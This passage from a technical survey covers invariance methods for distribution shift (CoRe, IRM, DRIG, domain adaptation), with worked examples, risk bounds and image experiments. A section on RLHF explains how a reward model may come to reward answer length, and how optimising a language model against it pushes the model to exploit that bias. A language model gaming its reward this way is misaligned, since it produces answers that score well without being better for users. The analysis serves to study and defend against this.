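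The theorem for paired views guarantees recovery of content only as a block, so an encoder might output the sum and difference of an object's horizontal and vertical positions instead of the positions themselves. If the positions are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, so are their sum and difference, and both descriptions fit the data equally well. In *Variance Fingerprints*, Smith (2026) addresses this by deliberately varying content by an amount that depends on a recorded setting s. For example, if the variances of the two positions are eˢ and e²ˢ, their sum and difference have covariance eˢ − e²ˢ, which is zero only when s = 0. Comparing images with different settings then reveals the original positions, provided that the variation remains Gaussian and some further conditions hold.

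For prediction, the block is usually enough, because a flexible predictor can undo any invertible mixing. Separating the features helps if a developer later finds that a supposedly stable feature has shifted and wants to remove only that one. However, Smith's image experiments use changes that target known features, and nobody has a list of the hidden style features.

### From recovered features to a bound on risk

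If an encoder recovered the core features exactly, any predictor built on its output would have the same risk under every change in style, as long as the joint distribution of labels and core features stayed the same. This guarantee is stronger than a bound that covers only shifts of limited size. But real encoders recover features only approximately, and a small average error in training does not limit the error after a shift.

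Suppose a network in the running example predicts C/2 when S is between −4 and 4, and S otherwise. With Gaussian variables, about 3.5 in 10,000 training inputs fall outside this range, so a training set of 1,000 inputs has at least a 70% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the network has the same training loss and CoRe penalty as the core-only fit. If style later shifts by 6, about 96% of inputs fall outside the range and the network's risk is about 35, compared with 0.5 for the core-only fit. Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear counterexample for IRM works in much the same way.

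For squared loss, we can still derive a bound that holds for any network, if we limit the shift in a different way. Let R be the expected risk in training and V the expected prediction variance within objects, which is CoRe's penalty with unlimited data. Assume that the mix of objects and labels stays the same, and that for any given object no style becomes more than κ times as common as it was in training. Then the risk in use is at most

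(√(R − V) + √(κV))².

To see why, let f̄ be the network's average prediction for an object over the training styles. The error Y − f is the sum of Y − f̄ and f̄ − f. The first part depends only on the object and its label, so its mean square is R − V both in training and in use. The second part has mean square V in training and therefore at most κV in use. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, which gives the bound.

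Suppose a network predicts a probability, with R = 0.04 and V = 0.01. If rare styles become up to four times as common (κ = 4), its risk is at most 0.14. For κ = 25 the bound is 0.45, which is useless because always predicting 1/2 has a risk of 0.25. A developer can estimate V for any architecture, using several images of each of a set of new objects. The developer has to assume a value for κ, because it depends on future data, and κ is infinite for styles that never occurred in training. A deep network can therefore have a guarantee for styles that its training data cover, but the guarantee does not extend to much larger shifts, as a linear model's can.

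*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) also offers bounds on performance outside the training distribution. Its method tries to identify which causal structure produced the data, so that the learner can impose the matching invariance. The finite-sample result for this step relies on a random-feature approximation, which replaces a richer class of functions with a finite set of randomly chosen ones. This result contributes to the missing theory, but it does not automatically apply to a network that learns all its features.

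### CoRe on images

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's experiments remain a useful test of how far the linear theory extends to deep networks, because they reverse or break a known link between style and label. But they are dated, since most use five-layer convolutional networks on images of 64 × 48 pixels or smaller. Each error rate is an average over five training runs on the same data, so the variation between runs does not show how much the results depend on the choice of images.

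| Task and style feature | Grouped examples | Pooled error, as in training | Pooled error, after shift | CoRe error, as in training | CoRe error, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, image quality | 5,000 of 20,000 | 2% | 65% | 13% | 28% |
| Gender, glasses | 500 of 16,982 | 2.0% | 38.5% | 5.9% | 24.1% |
| Adult or child, movement | 50 of 20,000 | 3% | 41% | 4% | 9% |
| Elephant or horse, colour | 250 of 1,850 | 24% | 52% | 30% | 30% |

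In the first task, the network had to detect glasses in photographs of celebrities. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the training images with glasses and left the others unchanged. The difference was barely visible to people. In the shifted test set, they compressed the images without glasses instead. Each CoRe group contained different photographs of one person wearing glasses, and images without glasses were not grouped.

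They then replaced these groups with pairs, each containing two copies of one image at different compression levels. CoRe's error on the reversed set fell from 28% to 13%. Adding the same copies to pooled training made almost no difference, because most images with glasses still had low quality. When they reduced the compression so that the two classes differed less in quality, pooled training did much better on the reversed set. They suggest that quality may then have been too weak a signal for the network to use.

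In the gender task, most men wore glasses and most women did not. In the shifted test set, all women wore glasses and no men did. The 500 grouped examples came from repeated photographs of the same people. When these examples included equal numbers of men and women, the error on the shifted set was 38.5% for pooled training and 24.1% for CoRe. When they included only men, CoRe's error rose to 35.7% on the shifted set and to 10.1% on ordinary test images. The error of pooled training on the shifted set also rose, to 49.4%. Pooled training ignores the groups, so that change must come from the photographs. Even so, repeated images from one class are a poor substitute for repeated images from both.

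Grouping images by label alone did not help in the reversed set. A related experiment changed the brightness of the photographs and compared three ways of grouping them. Grouping copies of one image worked best, followed by grouping different photographs of one person. When the groups contained different people who shared a label, CoRe's advantage over pooled training was much smaller. The gains therefore depend on knowing that two images show the same person, as the theory predicts, and not on penalising variance in general.

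The stick figures were synthetic, with height as the core feature, and children moved more than adults in the training images. Fifty pairs of images, each showing one figure in two slightly different poses, were enough to reduce the post-shift error from 41% to 9%. With 20 grouped examples, the results varied widely between runs, and with 500 or 2,000 they were similar to those with 50. This resembles the linear theorem, where a small number of independent style differences is enough and further ones add nothing. A drawing with a few joints probably has far fewer style features than a photograph.

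In the elephant and horse experiment, the added examples were greyscale copies of 250 elephant images. After the shift, the horses were grey and the elephants reddish brown. Elephants are already nearly grey, so the copies looked almost the same as the originals, but CoRe still learned from them to ignore colour.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tested whether CoRe makes ordinary data augmentation more efficient. They added 200 rotated copies to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. On rotated test digits, the error was 22% when they pooled the copies with the other images and 10% when they used CoRe, which links each copy to its original. The developer has to know the style feature in advance to make the copies, so this experiment tests how efficiently CoRe achieves invariance to a known feature, not whether it protects against hidden style.

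In another experiment, they made no deliberate change to style. They used five collections of photographs, each with ten people and just under 300 images, including the one on which they compared the four penalties. Across the five collections, test errors on new people ranged from 18.1% to 26.0% for pooled training and from 14.8% to 21.5% for CoRe. With so few people, accidental links are likely. For example, those with glasses may happen to stand in front of darker backgrounds. CoRe's advantage should shrink as the number of people grows.

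### Better features and CoRe together

The sceptics' argument about good features could already be tested in 2017. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen repeated the gender task with fixed features from a pretrained network, Inception V3, and trained only a logistic regression on top of them.

| Predictor | Error as in training | Error with glasses reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, pooled | 2.0% | 38.5% |
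| Small network, CoRe | 5.9% | 24.1% |
| Inception features, pooled | 5.5% | 30.3% |
| Inception features, CoRe | 5.9% | 21.7% |

Pretrained features helped after the shift, which supports the sceptics, but pooled training on them still did worse than the small network with CoRe. Adding CoRe to the pretrained features raised the error on ordinary images by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the small network, and reduced the error after the reversal by 8.6 points. One plausible explanation is that the pretrained features already partly separated faces from glasses, so the last layer could rely less on glasses without losing much other information.

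This design is also closer to the theory than training a whole network. The predictor is logistic regression, as in CoRe's theorem for unlimited shifts, but its inputs are fixed features instead of pixels. The theorem would apply if style moved these features along a few fixed directions and the other assumptions held. A developer can examine whether style does this by comparing the feature differences between paired images. Glasses still violate the assumption that style is continuous. The result shows that good features and an invariance penalty can complement each other, but one task with a network from that period isn't enough to determine how much CoRe would add to current pretrained models.

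### What the remaining errors show

If the two test sets were otherwise equally difficult, a predictor that ignored style would have the same error on both. The difference between the two error rates therefore roughly measures how much a predictor still relies on style. For the elephants and horses, CoRe reduced this difference from 28 percentage points to zero. Its error of 30% is still high for a choice between two animals, probably because the network learned little about their shapes from 1,850 small images.

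In the other tasks, the invariance was incomplete. The difference fell from 63 to 15 points for image quality, from 36.5 to 18.2 for glasses and gender, and from 38 to 5 for the stick figures. In the brightness experiment, CoRe's error was 6% on images like those in training and 25% after the reversal, which is hard to square with the authors' comment that brightness barely affected it.

Imperfect groups explain part of this. For image quality, grouping copies of one image instead of photographs of the same person removed more than half of CoRe's error on the reversed set. Compression accounts for little of the variation between two photographs of a person. The reversal also took image quality outside the range the groups covered. In training, images with glasses had quality settings around 30, with a standard deviation of 10, and after the reversal they had their original, higher quality.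 The bound with κ would have given little or no protection against this shift, yet CoRe's error was far below that of pooled training. The network had evidently generalised some of its invariance beyond the range of the groups, although no theorem guaranteed this.

Invariance can also fail to carry over fully to new people. In the gender task with balanced groups, CoRe's penalty was 0.01 on the training groups but 1.61 for women and 0.93 for men in the test data. Pooled training gave test penalties of 74.05 for women and 30.67 for men, so most of CoRe's reduction carried over.

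A low penalty on new people isn't conclusive either. With 99% men among the grouped examples, CoRe's penalty rounded to 0.00 for both men and women in the test data, but its error after the reversal was 32.9%. The scale of the scores may explain this, since dividing all scores by 10 reduces their variance by a factor of 100 without changing any classification. Dividing the variance within people by the variance between people avoids this problem, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also report this ratio for several experiments. Another possible explanation is that few people in the test groups appeared both with and without glasses, in which case the penalty could not detect reliance on glasses.

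Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, penalises differences between the network's scores for the original and altered versions. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that it is equivalent to a form of CoRe, and that later studies found mixed results. An attacker looks for changes to which the network is still sensitive, so a low average penalty over the training pairs protects much less against attacks than against accidental shifts.

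### Why methods fail in comparisons

When an invariance-based method fails to beat pooled training, the reason may be how its settings were chosen rather than its objective. In the running example, a developer might choose the λ that gives CoRe the lowest risk on validation data. If these data come from the training distribution, the best choice is always λ = 0, because the pooled fit minimises that risk, and CoRe is then identical to pooled training. If half of the validation examples have the reversed link, the best choice is an infinite λ.

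Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. On Colored MNIST, IRM had a clear advantage over pooled training only when they chose settings using data from the test environment. This suggests that the objective can produce a better predictor, but that a developer without test data may have no way to find it.

Optimisation can fail as well. A different optimiser improved IRMv1 on most tasks in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, and group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping before it helped consistently. When there are few groups, CoRe's penalty can be zero in most training steps. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained on batches of 120 images, so one pass through the 20,000 stick figures took 167 steps. The 50 pairs can have appeared in at most 50 of these steps, so the penalty was zero in at least 117.

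Better tuning doesn't help when the exact solution is wrong. In the running example with two environments, an infinite V-REx penalty selects a predictor that relies heavily on style, and further training only brings the network closer to that predictor. CoRe has the same problem when style never varies within a group. Both cases call for different data or a different invariance condition. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* changes the condition, and compares its method with baselines that impose the same invariance regardless of how the data were generated.

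Simple measurements can help distinguish these failures. If the penalty is large on the training groups, the problem is the optimiser or the penalty weight. If it is small on the training groups but large on new ones, relative to the variation between objects, this suggests that the network has memorised the groups. If it is small on both and the error still rises sharply after a shift, the groups probably do not vary in the feature that shifted, or the core features have changed too. Benchmarks that report only average accuracy can't separate these cases. A tie with pooled training is therefore good evidence about a method as people currently use it, but weaker evidence about its objective.

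### Language models

Similar problems arise when developers train language models with human feedback. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. If the preferred answers in the data are often longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. In this setting, length and tone are style variables, and the qualities people want are the core features.

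*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part for everything else. Its theorem gives conditions under which the learned representation recovers the first part up to an invertible transformation. The environments must vary enough, but only in how they affect the irrelevant features, and the reward must depend on the relevant features in the same way in every environment. The learned part must also contain enough information to predict the reward and be independent of the environment.

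Independence from the environment is as demanding here as it is for clinics when one of them sees sicker patients. If one environment contains answers from a strong language model and another contains answers from a weak one, even a perfect measure of quality violates the condition. The theorem assumes that environments affect only the irrelevant features, so developers would have to balance answer quality across environments before relying on the theorem.

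Even exact recovery would solve only part of the problem, because the language model is trained to produce answers with high scores. In the running example, let Y be the quality of an answer and S its length on some scale. The pooled reward model assigns the score C/6 + 2S/3, so one extra unit of length raises the score by 2/3 without improving the answer. The core feature C would have to increase by 4 to raise the score as much. Training on this reward therefore pushes S upwards, possibly far beyond the lengths in the preference data. A core-only reward removes this incentive. But a reward network that ignores length only within the range of its training data may respond to length again once the language model's answers leave that range, and training for high scores makes the language model more likely to find such answers.

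Developers can also apply the idea behind CoRe directly, by rewriting one answer at several lengths and penalising differences between the reward model's scores. These versions are invariant pairs only if they are equally good. Shortening an explanation may remove a necessary step, and a strong penalty would then teach the reward model to ignore whether the step is there.

When a model should answer a question the same way however it is worded, each question is a group and its wording is the style. The bound for arbitrary networks applies if the prediction is, for example, the probability that a statement is true. A developer can estimate V from new questions, each written in several wordings. But if a program generated those wordings and real users write differently, κ may be very large or infinite. Like the attackers in the image case, users may also deliberately search for a wording that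 changes the answer, and a low average variance over ordinary rewordings gives no guarantee against them.

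## When is it worth ignoring style?

Style often carries information about the label, so an invariant predictor is less accurate whenever style stays much as it was in training, as CoRe was on unshifted photographs. Some researchers would still discard style completely, others would protect only against shifts up to a chosen size, and others would adapt the predictor to each new environment.

### The price of invariance

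In the running example, a constant style shift δ gives these risks:

- pooled fit (1/6, 2/3): 1/6 + 4δ²/9
- CoRe fit with λ = 3, (1/3, 1/3): 1/4 + δ²/9
- core-only fit (1/2, 0): 1/2

| Shift \|δ\| | Pooled | λ = 3 | Core-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The pooled fit is the best of the three when |δ| is below 0.5, the λ = 3 fit is best between 0.5 and 1.5, and the core-only fit is best above 1.5. The standard deviation of style within an object is 0.5, so full invariance is the best choice only when style shifts by more than three of these standard deviations.

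If the shift is random and unrelated to the patient, only its mean square affects the expected risk. Suppose a clinic replaces its lamp with probability p, and a new lamp shifts style by 2, so the mean square is 4p. The pooled fit has the lowest expected risk of the three fits if p is below about 6%, and the λ = 3 fit does if p is between 6% and 56%. A developer who knows the mean square m can do better than all three, with a risk of 1/(2 + 1/(0.25 + m)). This is below 1/2, the risk of ignoring style, for every finite m, so the best predictor always keeps some weight on style. The gain can be small, though. At m = 4, the best fit has a style weight of 0.11 and a risk of 0.45.

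How much ignoring style raises the unshifted risk also depends on how well the core features predict the label. If the noise in C had variance 0.1 instead of 1, the risk would rise only from 0.07 to 0.09. With a variance of 4, it would rise from 0.19 to 0.80.

Shifts that follow the label favour invariance sooner. Let S = kY + ε, and let k fall from its training value of 1. The pooled fit is best until k reaches 0.5, the λ = 3 fit until about 0.2, and the core-only fit after that. Full invariance is therefore best once the link between style and label has lost about four fifths of its strength, even if the link hasn't reversed.

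### Discarding style

Before proposing an alternative, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual case for discarding style. Any fixed use of an unstable feature relies on a relationship with the label that may not hold in new data. The loss from discarding style is known (0.33 in the running example), whereas the loss from keeping it has no known limit.

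This argument is most convincing when a shift could depend on the label and nobody would notice it in time. It is weaker for features with a limited range, such as lamp brightness.

### Choosing a level of protection

Shen and colleagues prefer to limit the shifts they protect against. They point out that causal coefficients predict poorly under moderate shifts and that the training data often don't identify these coefficients.

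The causal coefficients can also be the worse choice under strong interventions if the interventions affect the label too. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, X has a causal coefficient of 2, and correlated interventions of strength α act on both X and Y, with α = 2 in the perturbed training environment. The risk works out to 1 + 0.03α for the causal coefficient and about 0.83 + 0.026α for DRIG with γ = 5. DRIG has the lower risk at every strength because X carries information about the intervention on Y. This holds only while the interventions on X and Y keep the same proportions as in training.

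Someone has to choose a finite limit on the shift, and the actual shift may exceed that limit or take a different form, such as reversing the link between style and label.

### Calibrating DRIG to a new environment

Data from the new environment can replace some of this guesswork. In Shen and colleagues' heart-rate task, a new hospital has its patients' measurements immediately but must wait two days for each label, so it will have many unlabelled cases and few labelled ones.

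Their method DRIG-A uses such data to choose DRIG's settings. With squared loss, the risk of a linear predictor depends only on the matrix G of average squares and products of the inputs and label. DRIG minimises the risk under the matrix

J = G₀ + Σ_k w_k (G_k − G₀), with w_k = γω_k,

where G₀ belongs to the reference environment. DRIG-A chooses the non-negative weights w_k that bring J closest to the matrix estimated in the new environment. Entries that involve the label count in proportion to the number of labelled cases, and the other entries in proportion to the number of unlabelled cases. The method also works without any labels.

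In the example with one flickering lamp, the two clinics differ only in the mean square of S, which is 1.25 in one and 1.75 in the other. If S has shifted by 1 in a third clinic, its mean square there is 2.25, so DRIG-A sets the weight to 2. The resulting fit, about (0.36, 0.29), has a risk of 0.36 in the third clinic, compared with 0.44 for the pooled fit to the first two and 0.50 for the core-only fit.

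DRIG-A can't adapt to a change unlike any in training. After a full reversal, the average product of C and S is −1 instead of 1, and no choice of weight changes that entry of J. The closest match has weight 0, which returns the original pooled fit. That match is still poor, so the developer would at least have a warning.

DRIG-A+ is more flexible because it replaces γ with a matrix of settings for the inputs, chosen from unlabelled cases, and a single number for the label, chosen from labelled cases. Shen and colleagues prove that its expected test error is lower than that of least squares fitted to the test data if there are enough unlabelled cases, few enough labelled ones, and the variance of the products of inputs and label meets a certain condition. The theorem doesn't specify these numbers of cases, and they acknowledge that it is unclear when the difference is substantial. In their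 gene expression data, both adaptive methods beat the methods that used only training data once a fairly small number of labelled cells was available. DRIG-A+ also beat least squares on the test labels, but by less as the number of labels grew.

### Using invariant components to adapt

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, start from components whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, such as core features. Gong and colleagues looked for the same kind of components. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers built only on such components are often not the most accurate, since they may discard many useful features. They use the components to adapt and check predictors.

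One use is to correct for a change in how common each label is. Let h be a classifier built on invariant components, and let w_j be the frequency of label j in the new environment divided by its frequency in training. Then

P_new(h = i) = Σ_j P_train(h = i, Y = j) · w_j.

The left-hand side requires only unlabelled inputs, and the probabilities on the right come from the training data. Suppose two classes are equally common in training and h classifies 80% of each correctly. If h assigns 62% of new cases to the first class, that class must make up 70% of them, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The weights are therefore 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, IW-CIP, fits a new invariant classifier to the training data with these weights.

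Their bound on its error in the new environment has three terms: the weighted training error, the error in the weights, and the largest deviation from invariance. Developers can't measure the last term without labels from the new environment. The error in the weights grows when h is a poor classifier. In the example, misjudging the 62% by one percentage point changes the estimated 70% by 1.7 points. If h were right for only 55% of each class, the same mistake would change the estimate by ten points.

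Another use is to prevent a failure of domain invariant projection (DIP), a popular method that looks for a representation with the same distribution in the training inputs and the new inputs. DIP compares these distributions without using the label, so it can select what Wu and colleagues call a label-flipping feature, whose correlation with the label changes sign. This happens under the reversal in the running example. With Gaussian variables, S and C each have the same distribution before and after the reversal, but no combination aC + bS with both weights nonzero does. DIP with a single linear feature must therefore use either S or C, and it selects S because the training risk is 0.2 with S and 0.5 with C. After the reversal, the risk with S is 3.4.

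Wu and colleagues' JointDIP adds the invariant components to the matching. This helps in the example because C and S are positively correlated in training and negatively correlated after the reversal, so the change is detectable in their joint distribution.

Invariant components also make it possible to detect a bad classifier without new labels. Suppose there are two classes, an invariant classifier has an error of 20% in the new environment, and another classifier disagrees with it on 70% of the inputs. Exactly one of the two classifiers is wrong on each input where they disagree. The invariant classifier is wrong on only 20% of all inputs, so the other must be wrong on at least 50%.

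### Relearning what style means

Eastwood and colleagues go further and relearn the relationship between style and label in each new environment, again without labels. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, needs a predictor based on stable features X_S, for which the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every environment. This predictor generates provisional labels, and a second model learns to predict them from the unstable features X_U.

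The provisional labels contain errors, but the method can correct for them. Let Ŷ be the provisional label, drawn at random with the probability the stable predictor assigns to each class, and let ε₀ and ε₁ be its accuracies when the true label is 0 and 1. If X_S and X_U are independent given the label, then

P(Y = 1 | X_U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

The method estimates both accuracies from the stable predictor's probabilities. The denominator is positive whenever X_S contains any information about the label. The second model can therefore learn the correct relationship from even a weak stable predictor, given enough unlabelled data.

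In one of Eastwood and colleagues' simulations, two classes are equally common and a stable bit matches the label in 75% of cases. An unstable bit matches it in 95% or 70% of training cases, depending on the environment, but in only 10% of test cases. The provisional labels are right in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. Among test cases where the unstable bit is 1, 40% receive the provisional label 1, which the formula corrects to the true share, (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 10%. The combined predictor then treats an unstable bit of 1 as evidence for label 0, and can be right in 90% of cases.

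| Test accuracy | Bits independent given the label | Bits dependent given the label |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 69.6% |
| Stable Feature Boosting | 89.2% | 88.6% |

The second column violates the independence condition, yet the method still works well. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may be weak in the test environment, or that a weaker condition may be enough. But independence can't simply be dropped. Suppose X_S and X_U are independent fair bits. The labels X_S·X_U and X_S·(1 − X_U) then have the same relationship with X_S but different relationships with X_U, and unlabelled data isn't enough to tell them apart.

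The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, the method improved on pooled training by 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on which kind of image was used for testing. On Camelyon17, a pathology data set, all methods performed similarly after proper tuning.

The same idea works for the reversal in the running example. If S = kY + ε, the covariance of C and S equals k, so we can tell from unlabelled inputs that k has changed from 1 to −1. The best weights become (1/6, −2/3), and the risk is 1/6 again.

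This requires the relationship between the label and the stable features to stay the same in the new environment. A change in label frequencies is enough to alter it. In the simulation, if the first class made up 70% of cases instead of 50%, its probability given a stable bit of 1 would rise from 75% to 87.5%, and the provisional labels would be miscalibrated. A developer could first estimate the new frequencies with Wu and colleagues' equation if the stable features still have the same distribution given the label.

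### When the core features change

Of the three fits, the core-only predictor is the most sensitive to changes in the core feature itself, because it discards the style information that could compensate. If C shifts by a constant η, perhaps because a laboratory changes its test, the core-only risk is 1/2 + η²/4, while the pooled risk is 1/6 + η²/36. If the disease becomes harder to recognise, so that C = 0.5Y + N, the core-only risk rises to 0.81 and the pooled risk only to 0.20.

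DRIG can protect against such changes if the training environments contain them. Suppose the noise in C has variance 1 in one clinic and 3 in another, while style behaves the same in both. With γ = 3, DRIG gives the weights (0.05, 0.76) and relies almost entirely on style. This is sensible if future clinics also differ in the noise in C, but the predictions could be badly wrong if their lamps differ instead.

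### When the label's own mechanism changes

The causes of a label may also start to affect it differently. For example, a new vaccine could change how strongly age predicts a disease. Methods that look for a fixed distribution of Y given its causes then fail. Goddard and Xiang address this case with environment-label separation, which requires that

P(Y = y | X_S = x) = ρ_y(x, ψᵉ(x)) in every environment e.

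Here X_S is a chosen subset of the inputs. The function ρ_y depends on the label but not on the environment, so the developer can learn it from the training data. The function ψᵉ depends on the environment but not on the label, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it.

Their two-class example shows how to find such functions. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and let X₂ be an effect of both. The influence of X₁ on Y may change between environments, but X₂ always equals g_y(X₁) plus noise with mean zero. Write p(x) for the probability of class 1 given X₁ = x. Averaging over the two classes gives

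E[X₂ | X₁ = x] = g₁(x)·p(x) + g₂(x)·(1 − p(x)).

Together with the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, this becomes a matrix equation:

(E[X₂ | X₁ = x], 1)ᵀ = V(x) · (p(x), 1 − p(x))ᵀ,

where V(x) has the rows (g₁(x), g₂(x)) and (1, 1). If g₁(x) and g₂(x) differ, V(x) has an inverse, and

p(x) = (E[X₂ | X₁ = x] − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x)).

Suppose X₁ is age and X₂ is a blood marker. Among 60-year-olds in the training hospitals, the marker averages 8 in patients with the disease and 3 in those without it. If it averages 5 among all 60-year-olds at a new hospital, 40% of them have the disease, whatever the share was in training.

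The classifier in this example uses the marker only to estimate the group's average, so a 60-year-old with a marker of 8 receives the same prediction as one with a marker of 3. If the marker's whole distribution given age and disease is stable, a developer could also use each person's marker value by applying Bayes' rule.

For L classes, the method needs L − 1 effects of the label, and Goddard and Xiang's sufficient conditions are:

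- The label directly influences each of these effects, and the equation and noise distribution of each effect are the same in every environment.
- X_S contains all other direct causes of these effects and nothing that the label influences.
- V(x) is invertible for every x.

A hidden cause of the label does harm only if it also influences the chosen effects. When there are fewer effects than the method needs, Goddard and Xiang assume a logistic model for the label probabilities, which they call a heuristic. Small errors also affect the estimate more when the problem is close to non-invertible. In the blood-marker example, an error of 0.1 in the average changes p by 0.02, but it would change p by 0.2 if the two class averages differed by only 0.5.

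Developers rarely know which inputs meet these conditions, so the algorithm searches over possible choices and minimises the estimated test error plus a penalty on differences between the training environments. The finite-sample theorem bounds how much more error the selected classifier has than the best valid one. With high probability, this extra error is at most the sum of terms for estimation error, the penalty at the best valid choice, the change in V⁻¹ between training and test, and the complexity of the search. For 750 test inputs, a 95% guarantee and losses between 0 and 1, one part of the complexity term alone adds about 0.10 to the bound. The bound therefore identifies sources of extra error but gives little indication of the accuracy to expect from samples of this size.

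Goddard and Xiang tested the method on a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which light from an LED passes through polarising filters to sensors. The task was to predict whether the LED's green component was at a low, medium or high level. Each of three environments restricted green to a different range, and each served once as the test environment. In 1,000 repetitions with subsamples of 750, the neural network version of their method beat all baselines in every environment. The average accuracy of an ordinary neural network and logistic regression was at most about 50% in the low and high environments. In the medium environment it was at most about 25%, which is worse than guessing among three levels.

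This experiment is good evidence that the method works in a physical system when its conditions hold. It is little evidence of how often they hold elsewhere, because Goddard and Xiang deliberately chose interventions that left the effects of green light unchanged. The baselines also did not use the unlabelled test inputs, so a comparison with a method that does, such as IW-CIP, would be more informative.

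### How much a developer needs to know about the shift

A rough limit on the shift can be enough to choose a fixed predictor. In the running example, suppose a developer knows only that |δ| is at most 2. The risk of the λ = 3 fit is then at most 0.19 above that of the best of the three fits, compared with up to 0.33 for the core-only fit and 1.44 for the pooled fit. If shifts above about 2.3 are possible, the core-only fit has the smallest worst-case excess. A developer could get such a limit from records of earlier lamp or scanner changes, but only for changes that don't follow the label.

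Unlabelled inputs can narrow the range further. If C is stable, the average of S − C estimates δ even when the new clinic has sicker patients. With 100 patients, the standard error is about 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish a shift of 0.5 from one of 1.5. The covariance of C and S shows whether the link has weakened or reversed. Neither check works if C has also shifted, because we can't tell from the inputs alone which feature changed.

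A clinic can detect that problem with labelled cases, and it needs fewer of them when the choice matters more. With Gaussian variables and δ = 2, the pooled fit's average squared error on 20 labelled patients would typically exceed the core-only fit's by about five standard errors. At δ = 1, where the risks are 0.61 and 0.50, a difference of two standard errors would take about 240 patients. A clinic that can wait for 20 labels can therefore rule out the largest mistakes. One that must treat its first patient immediately has to rely on an assumed limit.
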